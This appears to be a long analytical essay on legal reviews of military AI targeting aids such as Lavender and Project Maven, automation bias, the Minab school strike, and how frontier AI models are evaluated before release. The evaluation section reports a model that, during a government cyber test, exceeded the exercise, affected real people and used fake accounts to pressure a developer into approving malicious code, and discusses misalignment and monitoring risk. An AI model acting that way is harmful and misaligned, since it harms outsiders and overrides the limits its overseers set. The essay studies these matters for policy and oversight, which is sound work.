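*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that debates about military AI should focus on particular systems and their uses. That advice is useful here because "decision support" covers tasks ranging from planning routes to compiling kill lists.

Buchan would not review software that maps battlefield terrain. Yet planners use maps to locate targets, so SIPRI's test seems to cover maps too. The exclusion makes sense only if the map does not affect what the force attacks or how much civilian harm it expects.

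Some maps have that influence. Human Rights Watch describes an Israeli system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each according to how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that the army used it to help decide what it could do in an area and which weapons to use. Human Rights Watch also found data the military had posted online, apparently by mistake, whose population figures matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm what the army used these data for. A planner who relied on such a map could mistake a crowded block for a nearly empty one, and so misjudge proportionality. Such a map should count as a means of warfare even though it never recommends a target.

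A threat display shows where enemy forces are thought to be. If soldiers enter every position by hand, it is a faster version of a map with pins. But if learned software decides which vehicles to show as enemy, that software affects attacks in the same way as target-recognition software on a drone. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an Israeli colonel says everyone from headquarters to the individual soldier or pilot has "the same system with the same data". A single wrong symbol could therefore mislead all of them.

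A ranked target list is the clearest case, because its whole purpose is to influence what the force attacks.

| Tool | Means of warfare, on Buchan's approach | Method of warfare, on Klonowska's approach | US review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | No | No | No |
| Map of remaining civilians | Yes, if planners use it to approve attacks | Yes, if attacks regularly depend on it | Only as part of a weapon system |
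| Threat display | Yes, if software identifies the enemy | Yes, if attacks regularly depend on it | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Ranked target list | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a weapon system |

Oddly, the American rule requires lawyers to review a target recogniser inside one missile but lets them ignore software that chooses targets for every missile in the force. The broader approaches are hard to apply because almost any computer in a headquarters could contribute something to an attack, and a review office that handles two or three weapons a year can't examine them all.

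A workable limit would be to review only software whose output can change whom or what a force attacks, or how much civilian harm it expects. Gospel and Lavender would both qualify, even as the IDF describes them, because an analyst who investigates one building rather than another will propose different targets. For parties to the Protocol, this seems the better reading of Article 36. A state that rejects it should have to explain why a targeting error matters less when it passes through an analyst before reaching the weapon.

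### The software alone, or the whole targeting cell?

A reviewer who tested only Lavender's software could learn how well its scores separate known militants from other people, but the risk to civilians also depends on choices that officers make after delivery, most obviously the score threshold for marking someone as a militant. Suppose that at a threshold of 80, a system marks 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are militants. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 5,000 people, of whom only 3,000 are militants. The share of militants falls from 90 to 80 per cent over the whole list, but it is only 60 per cent among the new names. If the army has already attacked the people with the highest scores, it will attack the people in this new group next.

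A check on several hundred people at the old threshold would not reveal this. The reviewer should therefore approve a specific threshold, require results for each band of scores, and treat any lowering of the threshold as a change that needs new evidence. The law also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. An army can't satisfy that rule by showing that a list is right on average, because the doubt concerns each person on it.

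Staffing matters just as much. If a system suggests 100 targets a day and a proper check takes an hour, the army needs 100 hours of analysts' time each day. With three analysts on eight-hour shifts, each suggestion gets about 14 minutes. Checks can become superficial without anyone breaking a rule if the software gets faster while the number of analysts stays the same. A useful condition of use would limit how many suggestions each analyst may handle in a shift.

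The reviewer also has to assess tools that the army uses together. According to the journalists' sources, a tool called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a person on the list entered the family home. For a strike to work as intended, the person had to be a militant, the phone had to belong to that person, and the person had to still be at home when the bomb fell. If each of these conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would hold only about 73 per cent of the time. Three separate reviews, each covering one condition, could report 90 per cent accuracy and miss the lower combined figure.

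### Does the human check work?

The IDF defends both systems mainly by saying that humans make the decisions. This is partly a claim about how people behave at work that the army could test. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. Several experiments have looked for it in military tasks.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with several hundred people. Participants briefly saw a series of images, each marked with a symbol for friend or foe. They then had to remember which symbol went with one of the images and decide whether to fire. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, but its disagreements were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases, and overall accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, no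 better than guessing.

The form of the advice seems to matter too. In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which targets to engage, with and without automated help. Reliable help made them faster. But when a generally reliable aid made a mistake, accuracy fell more if the aid had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. This is a good reason to examine a ranked target list more strictly than a threat display. It also suggests that improving the software can make its remaining errors harder for people to catch.

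Training may help, but a little knowledge might not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

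None of these participants were intelligence analysts who had used the same system for months. Holbrook's participants could also check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory, whereas an analyst with enough time can open a file. The experiments therefore can't show how many of Lavender's errors its users caught, but they give a reviewer reason not to assume a human check removes most errors just because a procedure requires one.

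An army could measure how well analysts tell correct recommendations from wrong ones by using old cases whose answers it now knows. It would give analysts a mix of both under the usual time pressure and count how many of each they approve. For example, two analysts might each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct. The first approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, while the second approves 90 per cent of the correct ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

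| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Correct targets approved | 855 | 810 |
| Wrong targets approved | 90 | 20 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 9.5% | 2.4% |

The first analyst has barely improved on the software. An ordinary log of approvals would not show this, because a high approval rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them. The check that Lavender's users described, confirming that a target is a man, would do badly in such a test. It can catch only the women whom the system marked by mistake, and would pass every civilian man whom the system marked.

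### Would humans do better alone?

Unaided analysts also overlook reports, confuse people with similar names and get tired. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Even one of the officers who described the 20-second checks defended the system to +972 Magazine, trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is serious because software has no desire for revenge, and an analyst who sees all the relevant intelligence in one place may notice that a suspect's phone has changed hands.

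The IDF has not published a comparison that would support its claim. A fair trial would randomly split analysts into two groups and give both the same cases and the same amount of time, but only one group would use the tool. It would count how many civilians each group approved as targets and how many real targets each group missed. The correct answers would have to come from evidence the software had never used, such as captured personnel records. Otherwise the trial would partly measure how closely the software's output matched the intelligence files it was trained on.

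The trial would also have to account for the number of targets. Suppose unaided analysts find 50 targets a year, as Kochavi said they sometimes did, and get 10 per cent of them wrong, which makes five mistakes a year. If a system halves the error rate but produces 100 targets a day, the army makes five mistakes every day. Some of the extra targets will be real military objectives the army would otherwise have missed, and the comparison should include the benefit of attacking them. But an army that reports only its error rate per target could truthfully call its targeting more accurate while attacking far more civilians by mistake.

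## Project Maven: a targeting system that changed after it was fielded

A state that agrees to review target-recommendation systems must still decide when to review them, because such a system may never stop changing. The US military's Project Maven began in 2017 as software that marked objects in drone video. By 2026 it had become the Maven Smart System, which combined about 179 streams of data and supported thousands of strikes on Iran. Its sensors, models, users and purpose all changed in between, mostly while it was already in use.

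### From drone video to air strikes

Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project based on hundreds of interviews. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson says the original problem was that five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017. A startup had already spent $120,000 training a demonstration model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

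By the end of that year the team had installed its software in Somalia, where American special forces found it useless and disconnected it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), another interview, Manson explains that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered whenever it recognised an object in one frame but not the next. The team also had to choose between outlining a person and covering them with a blob, and a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. A reviewer who looked only at error rates would miss such a problem. The operators later resumed using the software, and during one live raid it marked somebody hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed.

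In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites and began to analyse text, photographs, security-camera footage and video from blimps. Its suppliers changed too. Google let its contract end in 2019 after employees protested. Another company maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Meanwhile the data-analysis company Palantir built the shared map display that became the Maven Smart System.

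Maven's purpose changed most in 2020, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began to test it for choosing targets to strike. The team also started training models on satellite images, although Janes notes that its software was originally meant for aerial video. In an October 2021 exercise, the corps scanned possible targets across 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia, then had two bombs dropped on a range, according to C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021).

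Developers updated the system in 90-day cycles tied to such exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counts at least 21 companies that took part, sometimes with several working on the same task. Another contractor tested the results continuously. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, they asked the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. That is encouraging, but it works only if operators can see the drop and have time to do the job another way.

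After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian forces. Manson says the algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks at first, so the team gathered new images, including some of the tank column heading for Kyiv, and had the software retrained overnight. By May the Americans were frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid the legal term "target". They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Ukraine's lawyers could have reviewed the rocket launchers that fired at these points, but they would probably have known very little about the model that identified the points.

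Maven then spread through all the US armed services, and NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. During an exercise that December, a rocket-launcher unit received targeting data through Maven while loading a launcher onto a transport plane, according to the Department of War. By the start of the war with Iran, the system also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Manson says that language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images.

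### When a review would have been due

Whether these changes required a legal review depends on how a state interprets the duty to conduct one. Buchan would require a review after a material change, and the 2016 British paper would require one after any change in use or capability. American policy, however, covers only weapons and their integral components.

| Step | What changed | Buchan's approach | British wording | US policy |
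|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2017 | First use, on drone video | Due if its marks help guide attacks | Due | Not due |
| More than 60 sites, 2018 | New kinds of data | Due if errors changed enough to affect attacks | Due | Not due |
| 18th Airborne Corps, 2020–21 | Satellite images, use for strikes | Due | Due | Arguable |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Snow, tanks, overnight retraining | Due | Due for each retrained version | Arguable |
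| Before the war with Iran | Language models, many more data feeds | Due if they affect which targets officers approve | Due | Arguable |

Maven's use in 2020 is the clearest case of a change that a 2017 review would have missed. A reviewer who approved the software in 2017 as an aid for people watching drone video would have had no evidence about satellite images and no reason to ask how it would affect a bombing decision. The updates made during the war in Ukraine are a harder case, because the software changed nightly and nobody could have held a full review every morning. Engineers could have tested each new version against limits approved in advance, but they would have needed test images of snow and Russian tanks, which the army was still gathering.

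The American column reads "arguable" because Maven increasingly works like part of a weapon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy lists finding targets, ranking them and cueing them to an operator as functions of semi-autonomous weapons. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. If the Pentagon's lawyers took the same view, Maven would need a legal review and testing, though not senior approval. They could instead argue that Maven passes information to many weapons but isn't integral to any of them.

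NATO's purchase adds another set of reviewers, since member states that belong to Additional Protocol I still have to make their own assessment.

Outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers reviewed Maven's 2017 software, its 2020 change of purpose, both or neither, because the United States classifies its review records and Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Probasco names the Pentagon's directive as the main policy on deploying AI responsibly, but the fact that a policy applies to Maven does not show that Maven was reviewed.

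### What the accuracy figures mean

The earliest public figures on Maven's accuracy seem to conflict, but both could be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. If software correctly marks 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video and also marks 90 bushes and shadows, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 53 per cent of its marks are wrong.

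The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The figures come from a Bloomberg report by Manson, which concerned the recognition of tanks and put Maven's rate in snow below 30 per cent.

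Developers have replaced or retrained the models many times since these figures appeared, so we cannot assume that Maven still misses four tanks in ten. The figures also left out details a reviewer would want, including how many images the testers used, how long the analysts had to look, and how often Maven and the analysts each mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank. They also did not measure how well analysts perform when they work with Maven, which is how it is normally used.

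No newer test of the same kind seems to be public. The closest available evidence is Manson's account of a related effort to put Maven's algorithms on drones so they could recognise Chinese warships. In 2025 the team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but the effort partly failed because the software was so hard to fit to different drones. That description includes no error rate, and a ship on open water is easier to recognise than a building in a town.

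### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and had struck 13,000 after a month. Manson put the count at over 12,000 in early April and noted that AI need not be the reason for so many strikes. But Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has credited AI with cutting some steps from hours or days to seconds. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion article citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

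On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in the Reuters article *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers. Stewart and Ali also report that an initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible, and that officials who prepared the target packages (the files that describe a target and justify striking it) appeared to have used outdated intelligence.

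Archived copies of the school's website show that it stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base and that this made the investigation "complex". President Trump has denied that the missile was American. The Associated Press's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) concludes that at least one US missile hit the school, though the number of munitions and the full list of the dead were still unknown in July.

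The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

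Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Both accounts could be true, because software can process an old record as designed and still send officers to the wrong building. They also leave Maven's role in this case unclear. Maven supported the opening bombardment as a whole, but nobody has published evidence that it proposed the school as a target or that a recognition model analyzed images of the building.

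### Three ways to strike the wrong building

One possible failure is that the model mislabels a recent, clear picture of a school as a barracks, perhaps because most buildings inside a perimeter wall in its training images were military. Testing before fielding is good at revealing this kind of error. Engineers can run pictures of schools, clinics and homes near military bases through the model and count the false alarms. They should count them per building, because a model that correctly identifies a base can still mislabel the school at its edge.

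The published reports point more towards outdated data than towards a faulty model. If an analyst entered a building in a database as part of a military base and it later became a school, a program that ranks the base's buildings by military value would rank it correctly given the outdated entry. Better image recognition would help only if someone also ran it on a new image.

If 2 per cent of the buildings in a target database change use each year, about 2 in 100 entries are wrong a year after the last check, and about 18 in 100 are wrong after ten years. An ordinary accuracy test can miss these errors completely if the testers take their correct answers from the same database, because the test then counts every outdated entry the software repeats as correct. Adding more data feeds may not help either, because three of Maven's 179 feeds could all have copied the same old entry, and an officer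 might mistake them for three independent confirmations.

Before fielding, testers can still check how the system treats old information by planting outdated entries among current ones and counting how many reach the final target list without a warning. If many do, the lawyer can require that every target carry the date of its latest picture, and that nobody approve a strike on a building near civilians without a recent one. Engineers can build this limit into the software so that it doesn't depend on an officer's memory. But no test in 2020 could have identified which records would be wrong in February 2026, because those errors can be found only from the dates and sources attached to each target in use.

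The remaining possibility is that the human check is rushed. One officer told Manson that the work felt like "Accept. Accept. Accept." Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, and that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour. If the same 20 people made all of those decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

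An army can also test this before fielding by giving officers old cases with known answers at the expected pace, but the result holds only for that pace. If a war doubles the number of recommendations and the staff stays the same, the test no longer describes what officers do, and the army won't know this without logs of how long each check took.

Haste may not explain the Minab strike. Militaries usually prepare targets for the first day of a planned attack in advance. If this was such a target, officials had time to check a new image before the war, and the more important mistake would be that nobody was required to. The reported warnings would be a different problem, because somebody had noticed that something was wrong. Investigators would need to know who received the warnings, when, and whether the target file included them.

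These failures can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies the existing process can make the same error faster.

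Learned software could also challenge such assumptions. A recogniser that compared new satellite images with the target database might flag a playground where the database lists a barracks. A member of the Maven team made a similar argument about a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven was not used, claiming that earlier use of AI on drone video would have saved the ten civilians killed. That claim is speculative, but the function seems feasible. Lewis says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. A legal reviewer is well placed to request such features.

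### Records that have to survive the strike

Because Maven changes so often, records of its use provide evidence that no trial before fielding could have produced. For each target, investigators would need the software version, the date and source of every piece of data, what the software recommended, who approved the target and how long they took, any warnings, and what the weapon hit. According to Probasco, Maven can already store damage assessments made after a strike, so some of these records may exist. The incident repository that US senators proposed would have collected such cases across the armed forces.

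Records are also the only way to establish who or what was responsible. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. If the logs record only that an officer approved the target, nobody can later tell whether a language model summarised the file and left out its date.

The records must reach someone who can act on them quickly. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. American and Israeli forces struck about 12,000 more targets within a month after that. Hudson argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A wartime commander would resist switching off a system that supports nearly every strike, with some reason, because the replacement might be slower manual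 work from the same old database. A narrower pause would be easier to defend. If stale intelligence was the suspected cause, the command could have suspended strikes on every target whose latest picture was as old as the one for Minab and had analysts recheck those places. A simple search would find those targets, provided that somebody had recorded the dates.

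## Assessing general AI models before release: what weapons reviews offer and lack

Claude, the language model that became part of Maven, is a general model that Anthropic trained to write, program, answer questions and operate other software, not specifically to help choose targets. The leading AI companies assess such models before releasing them, but mainly for other dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or acting against the developer's intentions. The assessors worry mostly about things the developer did not plan, whereas a weapons reviewer judges how an army intends to use a weapon.

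States reviewing weapons and AI companies assessing general models both have to judge learned software in advance from a limited number of trials. Most states have a legal duty to review their weapons, but they disclose almost nothing about the results. AI companies disclose much more, but they mostly decide for themselves what to test and what counts as safe enough.

### Who tests the models

Most testing takes place inside the companies. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after its own evaluations showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI itself set the threshold that Astra crossed, ran the tests and chose what to pause.

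Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. The second, from August 2026, covers February to July, according to a blog summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report rated two of four risks worse than before, but none above "low".

Governments test some models too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's general releases have. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software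 developer to approve malicious code. At a rate of 9 in 43, or about 21 per cent, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had nearly a 10 per cent chance of seeing no run that affected real people or organisations.

Outside evaluators are the third group. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The pilot covered one month of use at each company instead of one model at its release.

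California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them. Neither law requires a regulator's permission before release. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

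### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review of one claim in Anthropic's August report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight smaller claims. For example, it argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through a model's whole behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a model Anthropic was using only internally. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

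*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers therefore depended on evidence that Anthropic had selected and written up, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

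Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited abilities and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. A weapons reviewer might approve a drone because it rarely mistakes a bus for a tank, or because its battery is too small to reach a town. Both approvals could be sound, but the second would no longer hold once someone fitted a bigger battery. AI companies keep training more capable models, so a low rating based on a model's limited ability may not stay valid for long. The review appeared 97 days after the date it covered.

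The public also saw less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic left some examples out of the public report, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of that report were therefore likely to be too reassured, even though Anthropic had redacted nothing in the review itself.

A second case concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

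METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

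### Evaluators with desks inside the company

By then METR was working under new terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and promised that METR would publish its risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified.

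OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected that comparison a month before the terms appeared, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, of a kind that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

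Gyges is right about authority, since METR could not make Anthropic change anything. But METR's November findings were unwelcome enough to suggest that it can embarrass the company, which outsiders cannot do to a defence ministry whose reviews they never see.

Access alone is not enough either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to produce concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators. The November redactions show that Anthropic's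 practice is still far from this.

### Bills that would give the government a say

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), though none is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would answer Gyges's objection about authority by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

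According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, resembled the FRONTIER Act but was tougher in some provisions and milder in others. It would also have overridden much state law. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objected that the government seemed to have to meet an enormously high standard to block a model.

Any such law has to define which models it covers. A US executive order of 2023 set the threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that computing power is a poor measure of danger, and points out that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest chips. A rule based on computing power would miss nearly all the targeting aids that armies now fit to drones. Gupta and Reddie would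 judge a system by its demonstrated performance and the conditions of its use, much as a weapons reviewer does.

### The two practices side by side

| | Legal review of weapons | Assessment of general AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Article 36 for parties to the Protocol; national policy in the United States | Some duties to evaluate and disclose in California and the EU; much of the rest is voluntary |
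| Starting point | Study or development of the weapon | Mostly the company's choice |
| Standard | Treaties and customary law, with no general limit on error rates | Mostly the company's own risk thresholds |
| Who decides | The state that wants the weapon | The company that built the model |
| Power to refuse | Binding in some states, advisory in others | The company has it; its outside evaluators do not |
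| Conditions of use | The reviewer can attach them to the approval | The company's usage rules and safeguards |
| Trigger for a new assessment | A new weapon or a material change | A new model or the next periodic report |
| Publication | Usually the procedure at most | Public reports and outside reviews, with redactions |

In both practices, the organisation that wants the product also judges it. But a military lawyer who objects to a weapon can cite a rule that binds the state, whereas an evaluator who objects to a model can usually cite only the company's own promises, which the company can rewrite. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

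### What AI companies and regulators could borrow

The ideas here for borrowing from weapons reviews are inferences from comparing the two practices, except where a named author proposed them. The most valuable is probably the duty to begin the review when a state first studies a weapon. Starting early would matter even more for AI, because a prototype gun in a locked workshop endangers few people, while Mythos 5 affected strangers during a test. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Anthropic describes a review before internal use, but Calvin noted that its separate legal compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

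Nobody can test a model before it exists, but evaluators could agree with a company, before training starts, on the tests the company will run, the monitoring needed, and the results that would make the company stop. Similarly, in Copeland's early stage, designers learn what a weapon will have to do while it is still on the drawing board and cannot be tested.

Companies could also borrow the stated expected use, declaring for each model which tools it may operate, whether it has internet access, which safeguards are on and how closely humans supervise it. Without such a statement, people can dispute what a bad result means. The AISI runs had internet access on and the usual safeguards off, so a critic could overstate what they show about the public version, and a company could dismiss them too easily. Mowshowitz relays Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked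 back, stating that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". A configuration declared in advance would have shown whether that description was fair.

Conditions of use would need to be more binding than they are now. A developer's usage rules are mostly contract terms, and a powerful customer can refuse them, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "any lawful use". A regulator with the power to block a model could instead approve it on condition that, say, a human confirms every payment or deletion. Someone would then have to check that the condition still held. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. During that gap, an approval that relied on the classifier would have been unsound without anyone knowing.

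A rule on material changes would close another gap, because a model can become more dangerous without being released under a new name. The same network can do much more harm once the company lets it send emails, spend money or work unsupervised overnight. A regulator could list such changes in advance, along with retraining and the removal of a safeguard, and require the company to compare each version with the last one that evaluators assessed. With periodic reports alone, a change made in February might not be reported until August.

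Continuous learning would be harder to handle. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that systems that learn in real time and may alter their own program almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that weapons require. The same would probably apply to a general model that retrained itself every night on the day's work.

The buyer's own check also works well for general AI models, because the buyer often knows better than the developer how the model will be used. Anthropic can test how well Claude summarises documents, but it cannot know how old the records are in a particular army's target database. A state that adds a general model to a targeting system should therefore review the two together, whatever the developer has published. A small business that uses the same model to draft letters needs no such review. Between those extremes, hospitals, banks and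 local governments could share their test results, since few of them could run a full assessment alone.

### What each side should avoid copying

AI companies and regulators should not copy the part of weapons law that lets each state review its own weapons. Governments defend self-review by arguing that no state will let a rival inspect its arsenal. That argument is weaker for companies, which already operate under governments that inspect food, aircraft and banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted outside evaluators, so the remaining question is whether the companies can dismiss them.

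AI companies should also disclose whether a review took place, which has been kept secret for Maven. A company could publish a list of the models it has assessed, including those it uses only internally, with the date of each assessment and the assessor's name, and this would reveal very little to competitors.

Defence ministries, in turn, could learn from how METR and Anthropic handle confidential evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. A ministry could give the same right to a reviewer with security clearance, who could then write, for example, "the ministry withheld the error rates, and my conclusion depends on them". A parliament could use that disclosure to press the ministry for answers, and it would not help an enemy hide a tank from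 the targeting aid.

A ministry could also publish a short test summary that lists its claims separately, as Anthropic does in its risk report. For a target recogniser, the claims might be that the trials covered the expected terrain, that the false alarm rate in towns stayed below a stated limit, and that operators rejected most of the targets it marked wrongly. An outside reviewer could then dispute the third claim while accepting the first two. The ministry would have to withhold some figures for military secrecy, but it could still say which claims had passed outside review.

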